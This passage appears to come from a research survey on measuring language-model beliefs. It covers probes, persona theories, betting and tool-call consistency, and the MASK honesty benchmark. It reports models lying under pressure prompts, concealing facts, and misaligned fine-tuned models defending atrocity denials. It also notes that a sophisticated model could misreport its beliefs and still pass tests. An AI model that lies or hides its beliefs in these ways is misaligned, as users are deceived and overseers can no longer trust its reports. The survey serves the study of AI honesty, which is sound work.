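That control rules out blanket stubbornness, but the figures cover different sets of claims. The lift of 0.28 averages only two categories, denials of atrocities and praise for the people who committed them, while the 56% and 82% cover all 13, including simple errors such as naming K2 as the tallest mountain. For such errors the lift on Llama was only 0.01, yet the misaligned models defended them at high rates too. Sturgeon and colleagues concede in an appendix that the behavioural test therefore measures general rigidity, not something specific to misalignment.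 Training on bad medical advice may have taught the models to give wrong answers and stand by them, which would change what they report without changing what they believe. The case for a changed belief is much stronger for the historical claims, where the probe score also rose.

The two kinds of measurement agreed better for the fine-tuned characters. Among statements that a character would falsely accept, Llama stood by about 7% of those that scored one standard deviation below average on the probe and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak (0.21) but appeared in 14 of the 15 characters. The researchers found no such relationship within categories for the misaligned model.

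The researchers also doubt whether their probes measure belief. A probe trained on plain facts might instead respond to how likely or coherent a statement is, and "the aether transmits light" is a much more plausible falsehood than "Paris is in Germany". The probe doesn't seem to detect what the character would say, though. A second probe, trained to separate the falsehoods a character would accept from those it would reject, was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The model apparently represents what Darwin would endorse separately from what is true.

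How deeply a model takes on a character may depend less on the method than these results suggest. Berczi, Kim and colleagues report in *personascope measuring how deeply llms adopt personas* that on GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, a two-sentence system prompt produced a persona at least as deep as fine-tuning did. A commenter was sceptical, pointing to earlier work in which fine-tuned characters held up much better against adversarial prompts than prompted ones. The fine-tuned Darwin also shows that taking on a character deeply isn't the same as believing what the character believes.

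### The weights, the conversation or the character

All of this assumes that a single thing, the model, either believes a claim or pretends to. But thousands of people may be talking to the same model at once, and it may be playing a different part in each conversation. Before calling two answers contradictory, a tester has to decide whether the same believer gave both.

The simplest candidate for what holds the beliefs is the model itself, meaning the architecture and its weights. Chalmers rejects this candidate in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he discusses "quasi-beliefs", states that work like beliefs whether or not they are genuine beliefs. As Beckmann and Butlin summarise his reasons, a model is an abstract object, it doesn't change during a conversation as its instances do, and it behaves too differently in different settings for any one set of beliefs to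 fit it. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because a single conversation may pass through several data centres and a single chip handles many conversations. Chalmers instead attributes quasi-beliefs to the thread, a conversation with its accumulated memory, which survives even if the company switches to another model halfway through.

Goldstein and Lederman (2025) reach a similar conclusion from interpretationism. They look for the thing whose behaviour a simple, coherent set of beliefs and desires predicts well, and conclude that it is an instance, meaning the model as it runs in a particular conversation. They predict that an instance will try to be helpful, honest and harmless, and will also pursue any goals the prompt gives it.

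Beckmann and Butlin agree that the instance is a strong candidate, but they argue from what happens inside the model. Attention carries forward states that resemble beliefs and plans. For example, when Claude writes a rhyming couplet that ends in "rabbit", a feature for that word becomes active before the second line begins and influences the words leading up to it. A different model taking over mid-line would have to reread the text and form its own plan, perhaps ending in "habit". They conclude that a conversation that switches models this way contains two successive minds, while Chalmers would count one.

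They then propose two further candidates for the believer, both based on personas. They define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that recurs across settings and makes sense as a character. The clearest example is the helpful assistant. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that later training draws out and refines the assistant. The "evil" character that emerges from misalignment training seems to be another persona, since different narrow datasets produce much the same character. On the *instance-persona* view, the believer is one persona within one conversation. On the *model-persona* view, the believer is the machinery in the model that produces the persona wherever it appears.

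Suppose a model says Canberra is the capital of Australia and later says Sydney is, sincerely both times. Whether that counts as a contradiction depends on which view of belief one takes.

| What holds the belief | Two conversations, same persona | One conversation, persona changes | One conversation, model replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Contradiction | Contradiction | Two believers |
| Thread | Two believers | Contradiction | Contradiction |
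| Instance | Two believers | Contradiction | Two believers |
| Instance-persona | Two believers | Two believers | Two believers |
| Model-persona | Contradiction | Two believers | Two believers |

A contradiction in this sense can be a change of mind, if the believer had a reason to revise its answer. But between two believers, even an unexplained difference is only a disagreement. In the Sydney case, testers usually compare a conversation in which the user suggested Sydney with one in which nobody did, so someone who attributes beliefs to threads or instances can't treat a mismatch as proof of insincerity.

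On the persona views, if the character changes partway through a conversation, the new one still has access to everything the old one represented, so it starts with another mind's memories. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this counts against these views. In a small experiment on Qwen3-32B, they also found that a persona depends partly on stored activations from its own earlier replies. The model had drifted into a mystical character and, when asked "who are you?", called itself a ghost in the machine ten times out of ten. When they edited the activations stored for its past replies but left the text unchanged, it called itself a language model every time.

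It's also unclear when playing a character turns into being one. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* describes an exchange in which Chalmers argued that Claude "realizes" the assistant rather than role-playing it. Jack Lindsey asked what Chalmers would say about a transcript in which the model supplies John F. Kennedy's lines. It would be odd to say the model realizes Kennedy, but the process that produces his lines looks much like the one that produces the assistant's.

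Beckmann and Butlin use the Darwin results to distinguish roles from personas. They call Darwin a role, a shallow character layered on top of a persona, because playing him leaves the model's representation of truth mostly intact. On this account, the assistant is pretending when it says, as Darwin, that the aether exists.

Emergent misalignment is harder to classify. Beckmann and Butlin report that Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that the direction separating true from false claims in a model depends on the active persona. If so, the higher probe scores for Holocaust denial may show that a different character is now answering, and the assistant's beliefs may never have changed. Other researchers have found that subtracting the "evil" direction from a misaligned model's activations suppresses its bad behaviour. A tester could do this and ask about the Holocaust again. If both the correct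 answers and the original probe scores returned, the training would have changed which character was speaking without erasing the assistant's beliefs.

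## Whether choices, bets and tool calls fit the stated belief

A tester can compare what a model says about a claim with what it chooses when the outcome depends on that claim. The comparison is sharpest when both can be put into numbers, and a bet does this. Suppose a model says there is a 60% chance of rain in Canberra tomorrow. If someone with degree of belief p risks s dollars to win w dollars, then

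expected gain = p × w − (1 − p) × s

A bet that risks s to win w has a positive expected gain when p, the probability of winning, is greater than s ÷ (s + w), the break-even point. Suppose a model says the chance of rain is 60% and is offered bets that it will rain. It should refuse to risk $2 to win $1, because that bet breaks even at 67% and would lose 20 cents on average. It should accept a bet that risks $1 to win $2, which breaks even at 33% and would gain 80 cents on average. If it refuses the second bet, it is acting as if the chance of rain were less than one in three.

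The tester needs more lopsided bets to measure belief in a well-known fact. A model that is 70% sure that Australia's parliament is in Canberra and a model that is 99% sure should both accept the two bets above, but only the surer model should risk $9 to win $1.

### Pay-offs for a model that cannot be paid

A model cannot collect what it wins in a bet. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that testers have little basis for assumptions about a model's preferences. A refused bet might therefore reflect a low degree of belief, a dislike of gambling or indifference to points.

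One reply is that bets can test a model's belief even if the model doesn't want the winnings. A financial adviser can recommend the right bet to a client without sharing in the money. Similarly, if the tester states the pay-offs and the model chooses according to them, its choices still depend on how likely it takes the claim to be.

Testers can check a model's betting on a question where the probability isn't in doubt. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave seven instruction-tuned models an imaginary $100 and a market on a fair coin toss, with heads priced at either 25% or 75%. They asked each model to maximise either its expected money or the logarithm of its money, which favours smaller stakes. GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models placed the ideal bet every time. Only Google's small Gemma 2 9B ever bet on the wrong side.

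Models follow pay-offs less well in some tasks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and declining to answer scored zero. A model should therefore answer only if its confidence is at least λ ÷ (1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. At penalties of 10 or more, the share of decisions that fitted a model's stated confidence ranged from 12% to 62% across the models. Telling the models to use that confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

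The stated confidence was still useful. When the researchers applied the break-even rule to it themselves, GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. Wang and colleagues suspect a deep-seated tendency to answer regardless of the penalty. The coin toss wouldn't reveal this tendency because it includes no question to answer. A tester therefore needs to check that a model follows pay-offs in the same kind of task as the real test.

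### Bets against the model's own forecast

Pal and colleagues then moved from coins to real forecasts, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had opened after every model's training data ended. They measured each model's confidence both by asking for it and by reading the probabilities of the tokens for "true" and "false". In a separate prompt, they gave the model the market's probability, asked it to bet, and stressed that the bet should follow its beliefs.

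No model placed more than 79% of its bets on the side its confidence favoured, and the GPT models placed most of theirs on the wrong side. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm of their money, most models' bets were further from the ideal than not betting would have been.

The betting prompt included a market price, which the confidence question lacked, and that price is evidence about what other forecasters think. But a model that moved its estimate part of the way towards the price should still bet on the same side. It would change sides only if its estimate moved past the price, which is possible because the models may update badly. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, found that models' probabilities after new evidence differed from the correct update by as much as 30% on average.

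The models may also have bet on the more likely outcome instead of the better-priced one. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market price implies 80%, it should bet against the event, because "yes" is overpriced even though the event is more likely than not. The coin toss couldn't expose this mistake, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely. The models' bets were at least consistent, in that the side they chose when maximising money correlated at about 0.9 with the side they chose when maximising its logarithm.

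Better-calibrated models didn't reliably act more consistently with their stated beliefs. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the claims it rates as 70% likely are true. Across all the experiments, the average correlation with consistent action was only 0.17 for calibration, compared with 0.51 for task accuracy.

Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both are probably partly right. The confidence measures may miss whatever the model relies on when it acts, or the model may have no fixed confidence to measure. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives another reason to doubt the measures. If stated confidence mainly reflects how committed a model is to its answer, it is a poor guide to how likely the model thinks the answer is to be correct.

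### What a choice reveals beyond the stated probability

Yamin and colleagues looked for a test that works without knowing what the model wants. They ask whether the stated probability contains everything the model is using. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses the disease in 20 of them. If 12 of those 20 patients have the disease, compared with 18 of the other 80, the model has told apart patients to whom it gave the same number. It knows more than it says. A stated probability passes the test if

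P(disease | stated probability and action) = P(disease | stated probability)

The researchers also require that, as the model's stated probability of disease rises, its choices shift towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. Without this condition, a model that reported random probabilities and chose at random would pass.

They prove that these two conditions are all a tester can check from outside. If both hold, the choices could have come from a roughly rational agent that believes the stated probability and has some set of preferences. If either fails, no set of preferences would make such an agent choose that way. The proof covers agents that choose with some randomness, but assumes that their preferences depend only on the action and the patient's condition. Without that restriction, a tester could explain any behaviour by inventing a preference for it.

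The experiments covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases for each and five repetitions. The models were GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The model gave a probability in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the first condition, though often not by much. Using the model's action along with its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 15% on average for Llama, but only about 5% for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The second condition clearly held in nine combinations, clearly failed in one (Llama on fever), and was borderline in the other six.

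The researchers also told the models that their estimates would be scored with a rule that rewards honest probabilities. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama's answers changed substantially more, which suggests that its stated probabilities depend heavily on how the question is asked.

A model can fail the first condition without withholding anything. If its stated probability and its action are two rough readings of the same belief, together they will predict the diagnosis better than either alone. Passing is also limited evidence because, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, a sophisticated enough model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

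### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, assume that for each case a model has one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1, and that every answer is a noisy reading of it. Drawing on interpretationism, they consider it useful to say that the model has a degree of belief if z, estimated from some answers, predicts the rest.

Nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, were tested on 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the models judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, they forecast which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

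Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely the claim was, as a number, as one of five ranges and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve formed four sets of three, and within each set the same break-even point appeared in three different forms. In the set with a break-even point of one third, for instance, the prompts for kidney disease told the model:

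- to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3%;
- that missing a case cost twice as much as screening a healthy patient;
- that a bet would gain 2 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 otherwise.

For every yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder connect the hidden number to the choice with the equation

log-odds of choosing yes = α + β × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The researchers estimate a separate α and β for each prompt from the model's choices. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when the log-odds of z equals −α ÷ β, and a larger β makes the switch between yes and no sharper.

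For example, suppose α = 1.39 and β = 2, which put the switching point at one third, and z = 0.6 (all invented values). The model's log-odds are then 0.41, so the right-hand side is about 2.2 and the model accepts the bet 90% of the time. A tester who saw only a refusal of this good bet might conclude that the model had no belief, even though its behaviour over many bets fits a degree of belief of 60%.

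The researchers fitted the equations on one group of cases and tested them on another. For each new case, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered a pair of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict, and predictability rose broadly with general ability.

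A flexible enough statistical model can fit almost any data, so the harder tests matter more. For the strongest models, predictions stayed accurate when the researchers left out of the fitting one of the three forms (such as bets), one of the three areas, or both. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the single stated probability did over 90% as well as all the other answers combined, which makes it a much better measure of belief than the betting results of Pal and colleagues suggest.

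The fitted switching points also show whether the models followed the pay-offs. GPT-5.6 Terra's were closest to those specified in the instructions. Weaker models often needed more confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision presented in another form. Their choices still tracked z, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't hold them as probabilities they can apply exactly.

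Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a model's belief changes while it reasons. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each one. Over 30 cases per area, about half the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from which line of reasoning it had followed. Answers given after one line of reasoning usually predicted decisions made after that same line best, but they also predicted decisions made after other lines to some extent. This gives some support to Goldstein and Lederman's view that beliefs belong to the instance running in a particular conversation, although instances of the same model seem to share many beliefs.

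All the questions in these experiments were neutral. No user wanted to hear that the patient was healthy, so the models had no reason to deny what they had worked out. In the Sydney case, a model that fully went along with the user could give Sydney a 95% probability, bet on it and book the flight. A single hidden number, z, would predict all of these answers whether the model believed them or was pretending. A better test would estimate z from neutral prompts and then add the user's remark. If the stated probability moved to Sydney while the bets stayed with Canberra, that would be evidence that the model had changed its report rather than its belief. If the probability, bets and bookings all moved to Sydney, the model might have formed a belief for the conversation or might be pretending consistently.

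The bets would also need different odds, because every break-even point Smolin and Wilder used was one third or lower. At those odds, an ideal bettor who was 60% sure would make the same choices as one who was 99% sure. Because the study contains no matched pair, it can't show whether preference tuning makes a model's answers more or less coherent.

### Three causes of a mismatch

Suppose a model says it is 90% sure that Australia's parliament is in Canberra, then books a flight to Sydney for someone who wants to visit parliament. The model may have no belief about where parliament is and base each answer on the prompt's wording. It may have the belief but unusual preferences, such as a strong wish to save the visitor money. Or it may have the belief and ordinary preferences but fail to turn them into the right booking.

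| Cause | What the choices look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No belief | Answers and choices vary with the wording, and no single number predicts them | Ask for many judgements and decisions about the same claim |
| Odd preferences | Choices are orderly, but the model switches at an unexpected point | Change the pay-offs, or present the same decision in another form |
| Failure to turn belief into action | Most answers and choices fit the belief, but some actions do not | Allow more reasoning, or apply the decision rule to the stated belief from outside |

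The weaker models' reluctance to bet looks like an odd preference, since their other decisions still followed z, and Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make it reasonable. The behavior of the models that wouldn't decline hard questions is harder to interpret. Their scores improved when the researchers applied the rule for them, which could mean either that the models failed to act on their beliefs or that they strongly preferred to answer.

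### An agent that reports a wall and walks into it

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure beliefs, preferences and actions separately. They studied gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, in a maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They analysed 3,194 moves from 200 attempts.

The researchers used probes to estimate what the model represented about its position, the key and the door. To estimate its preferences, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a series of choices to the values that would best explain them. They then calculated

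belief–action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken

where both expected values use the model's estimated beliefs and preferences. In the flight example, suppose the model puts 90% on Canberra and values the right city at 1 and the wrong one at 0. The Canberra flight is worth 0.9 and the Sydney flight 0.1, so booking Sydney leaves a gap of 0.8. A model that was 90% sure of Sydney would have no gap if it booked the same flight, although it would be wrong about the capital.

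The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, but the probes became less accurate. On maze states they hadn't been trained on, they identified the model's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The model apparently got better at acting on what it represented without representing its position more precisely.

However, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The estimated preferences predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, and guessing among the four possible moves would get about 25%. Some of the gap before reasoning may therefore come from a poor estimate of what the model was trying to do.

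In three failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to walk into it. The researchers hand-picked these examples, and the reports came from separate runs, but a larger analysis gave a similar result. The researchers stopped the model at many points in its reasoning to see which move it favoured and what it reported about its surroundings. The favoured move changed 682 times, and at least one report changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases.

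The written reasoning had much more influence. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model always switched to that choice if it had previously given its favoured move a probability below 70%. Even at 95% or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the favoured move only 9.6% of the time. In this maze, the inserted claim could outweigh the map even though the model could still read the map correctly.

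### Tool calls as evidence of belief

An assistant's use of web search or a calculator can also be compared with its confidence, because it should look something up when it is unsure. Pal and colleagues asked their seven models trivia questions and offered a search tool, which the prompt described as reliable and told them to use only when unsure. They let the threshold for "unsure" vary between models and checked only whether each model searched less often as its confidence rose. Most did, but the relationship was moderate, and it was close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and for Llama's token probabilities. Models often answered without searching even when their measured confidence was near zero.

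*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested each model on every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for that model if it failed even once. The researchers then offered four tuned assistants a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The table gives the arithmetic results as shares of all problems.

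| Model | Needed the calculator but didn't call it | Called it without needing it | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.1% | 8.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 39.0% | 15.0% | 54.0% |

On TruthfulQA, the total ranged from 30.8% to 41.8%. The two kinds of mismatch should be weighted differently. If using a calculator has no downside, it makes sense for a model to check an answer it could probably work out alone, much as Bratman's climber checks a ladder. Most of Qwen3-8B's arithmetic mismatches could therefore reflect a cautious preference. Llama-3.2-3B's failures to use a calculator on sums it couldn't reliably do are harder to justify.

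Cheng and colleagues tested whether the models' activations encoded the need for a tool. They trained one probe to predict from the activations whether the tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. In the two models traced in detail, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the first probe was right in most of the cases where the model called an unnecessary tool or failed to call a necessary one. This happened even when the probe was very confident. At the last token of the question, just before the model starts its reply, the late-layer directions for "needs a tool" and "will call a tool" were almost perpendicular.

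The researchers then forced each model to call the tool when the first probe said it was necessary and to answer directly when it wasn't. On new arithmetic problems, mismatches fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The improvements on TruthfulQA were smaller. (Editing the model's own representation of the decision is a different kind of test, which a later section covers.)

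Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing, but the probe's success doesn't establish that the models knew. The probe learned from labels the researchers supplied, and it may have picked up how long or complicated a sum was. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty is easier to see on the surface of an arithmetic problem than of a factual question, and the probes did worse on TruthfulQA. Herrmann and Levinstein would also ask whether the model uses the signal. If the signal doesn't affect the decision to call a tool, it may only reflect the problem's difficulty, in which case the model would have no belief for its tool calls to contradict. A tester could check whether the signal affects other behavior, such as whether the model warns the user that its answer may be wrong.

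## Consistency across wordings, consequences and incentives to lie

A tester can ask about one fact in many ways and check whether the answers fit together, without using bets or tool calls. A model is consistent across paraphrases if it gives the same answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Which city is Australia's capital?" It is consistent across logical consequences if, having said that Canberra is the capital and that parliament sits in the capital, it also says that parliament sits in Canberra. By the contrapositive, a model that accepts that parliament sits in the capital but denies that it sits in Canberra should also deny that Canberra is the capital.

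A model is consistent across incentives if it gives the same answer whether or not it has a reason to mislead. Suppose it writes replies for a Sydney hotel that advertises itself as the best address in the nation's capital, and a guest asks whether Sydney is the capital. A model that says yes to the guest but answers "Canberra" when asked neutrally for Australia's capital fails this test, even if its neutral answers never vary.

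### From paraphrases to neighbouring questions

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models were consistent across paraphrases and logical consequences. The models had about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and were fine-tuned to check facts or answer questions rather than to be assistants. They gave matching answers to paraphrases less than 70% of the time, and their results on logical consequences were mixed.

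Hase and colleagues also edited single answers to see what else changed. If an edit makes a model deny that a viper is a vertebrate, the model should also deny that vipers are vertebrates but still say that a viper is venomous. But the edits revealed many nonsensical links between unrelated claims. They concluded that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent.

Testing contrapositives can expose contradictions that an ordinary test of consequences hides. In an invented example, a model accepts that all vertebrates have brains and then answers questions about 100 animals. It classifies 90 as vertebrates with brains, 6 as vertebrates without brains, and 4 as non-vertebrates without brains. The middle 6 contradict the rule, and they lower the score on both tests. The model says that 90 of the 96 animals it calls vertebrates have brains, so it is 94% consistent on the ordinary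 test. On the contrapositive test it is only 40% consistent, because it classifies just 4 of the 10 animals without brains as non-vertebrates.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider set of related questions in *Illusions of Confidence?*. They took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a tuned assistant, had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one case, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until other agents in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis.

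The researchers suspected that a model would hold on to a fact more firmly if it also knew the facts around it. They collected 2,000 facts and wrote an average of about eight "neighbour" questions for each, covering its prerequisites, implications and associated topics. Their measure combines the answers:

neighbour-consistency score = share of correct answers to the main question × geometric mean of the shares of correct answers to its neighbours

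The geometric mean of four shares is the fourth root of their product. Suppose a model always names Canberra correctly and answers four neighbouring questions correctly 100%, 90%, 90% and 20% of the time. Its score is 0.63, compared with 0.75 for an ordinary average, because one weak result lowers a geometric mean more. If the model always gets one of the four questions wrong, its score is zero.

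Xu and colleagues then tested four assistants on facts that the assistants had almost always answered correctly. In some tests, other agents gave a wrong answer or discussed a rival answer. In others, the misleading material came from sources such as blogs, newspapers and academic papers. The table gives the percentage fall in accuracy for the 35% of facts with the highest neighbour-consistency scores and the 35% with the lowest.

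| Model | Peers, high-scoring facts | Peers, low-scoring facts | Sources, high-scoring facts | Sources, low-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.0 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 17.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| OLMo2-32B-Instruct | 18.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 19.3 |

The score clearly predicts something that repeating the question does not. The gap persisted in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, with no clear trend by size. But accuracy on the high-scoring facts also fell, by 11% to 19%, so knowing the surrounding facts only partly protects accuracy.

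Some of the misleading context was true. If the right answer was Newton, the other agents might discuss accurate facts about Leibniz. Those facts aren't evidence against Newton, so a model that switches after reading them isn't revising a belief the way a careful person would. Asking the models to reconsider their answers reduced the effect of misleading context in nearly every setting. Having them reason in writing first was less reliable. On Qwen3-30B-Instruct's high-scoring facts, it increased the fall caused by misleading sources from 14.6% to 33.9%.

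The measure has a drawback in the Sydney case, because it counts correct answers rather than answers that agree with each other. A model that believed Sydney was the capital and answered every related question accordingly would score zero. To detect a false belief, a tester would have to count the answers that fit what the model said about the capital.

### How MASK tells a lie from an error

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared models' neutral answers with their answers under pressure in *The MASK Benchmark*. The benchmark, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. They treat a model's answer to a factual question as its belief if the model is under no direct pressure to deceive and its answers to related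 questions agree.

Each example concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the page that hosts the benchmark's leaderboard, sets out the procedure for yes-or-no claims:

1. The tester gives the model a pressure prompt once. This is a scenario, written by a person, in which a false statement would serve some goal.
2. In separate neutral prompts, the tester asks the main question three times, for example whether living woolly mammoths can be found in San Diego Zoo.
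3. If the three answers agree, the tester asks two related questions once each.
4. If all five answers fit together, they count as the model's belief. Otherwise, the model has "no belief" about the claim.
5. A judge model works out which version of the claim each reply supports, and a program compares the pressured statement with the belief.

For numerical claims, the tester uses only the repeated question. The judge treats a vague reply such as "some people say" as evasive. To check the judges, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their final verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

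The true answer doesn't affect whether the model is judged to have lied. It is used only for a separate accuracy score, which compares the model's belief with the facts. In the hotel example, the verdicts would be as follows.

| Neutral answers | Reply to the guest | Belief | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Accurate | Honest |
| Canberra | Sydney | Accurate | Lie |
| Sydney | Sydney | Inaccurate | Honest |
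| Sydney | Canberra | Inaccurate | Lie, although true |
| Inconsistent | Sydney | None | Not counted as a lie |

The rule for inconsistent answers is strict. If a model gave the answer that fits its belief 95% of the time, independently on each question, all five answers would agree only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). At 80%, they would agree about 33% of the time. The rule avoids counting confused models as lying, but it also raises their honesty scores.

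There are six kinds of scenario. A model may have to report a well-known fact when a lie would be useful, repeat an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a misleading draft, produce disinformation, or conceal facts given in its system prompt. The last kind makes up 27% of the private examples and has no neutral questions. Instead, the tester assumes that the model believes the facts in the system prompt. Ren and colleagues chose scenarios in which the output could plausibly mislead someone, but the benchmark does not test whether the model intends to deceive.

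### Scores by model and scale

The original experiments covered 30 models, all instruction-tuned or chat models in the published results. The table shows a selection. "Neither" covers evasions and missing beliefs, and the last column is the share of honest answers among honest answers and lies.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accuracy | Honest share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
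| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% | 33% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% | 51% |

MASK's main honesty score is 100% minus the share of lies. The very small Llama 3.2 1B scores 86.9%, higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly because it seldom gives a clear answer that contradicts a stable belief. A reader commenting on *The MASK Benchmark* on the forum LessWrong suggested counting only honest answers and lies, as in the last column, which puts Claude well ahead.

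The same problem affects the results on scale. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while the honesty score fell (−0.60). But larger models also passed the consistency checks more often, which gave them more chances to lie by MASK's definition. When the researchers removed the cases in which a model had no belief, the link between size and dishonesty weakened. It disappeared on a stricter measure, which counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts. In a forum post about *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers wrote that they were confident only that honesty doesn't improve with scale, not that it falls.

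Later models vary much more. On the 500 private examples, Scale Labs gives the best model an honesty score of 96.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3% with written reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental scores 55.9% and Mistral Medium 3 scores 42.6%. The top score has barely changed since September 2025, when the best result in Scale AI's *MASK* was 96.1%. On the public examples, *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports scores of 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for Code World Model, a coding model from Meta.

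These scores count evasions as honest. Scale Labs reports that evasions and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of results across models. If that range holds for the top model, it openly states its belief in about 61% to 71% of cases.

The scores don't measure how often models lie in ordinary use either, because the people who wrote the pressure prompts tested them on seven existing models and looked for ones that made the models lie. Reasoning before answering doesn't affect every model the same way. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72.3% to 82.1%, but o3-mini scored between 46.8% and 49.7% at all three levels of reasoning effort. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%.

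Ren and colleagues infer from their results on scale that a high score probably depends more on design decisions and fine-tuning than on abilities learned in pre-training. That is plausible, but they did not test a matched pair of models that could isolate the effect of preference tuning.

### What a neutral answer can hide

MASK assumes that a neutral answer reveals the model's belief. But training can shape neutral answers as well as those given under pressure. If one of the censored Qwen3 models discussed earlier gave the censored answer to all five neutral questions, MASK would record that answer as the model's belief. If the model then repeated it under pressure, MASK would classify the answer as honest but mistaken.

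The same could happen with Australia's capital. Suppose preference tuning had taught a model to answer "Sydney" to every question about the capital, while it still planned journeys to parliament as if parliament were in Canberra. MASK would record this as a false belief, although the better explanation is that tuning changed only what the model reports. MASK can detect a lie that a model tells only under pressure, but not one it tells all the time. Ren and colleagues illustrate belief with a model that thinks Paris is the capital of France and gives directions to Paris when someone wants to reach the capital. That notion of belief is broader than the one their test uses, which relies on answers to direct or closely related questions.

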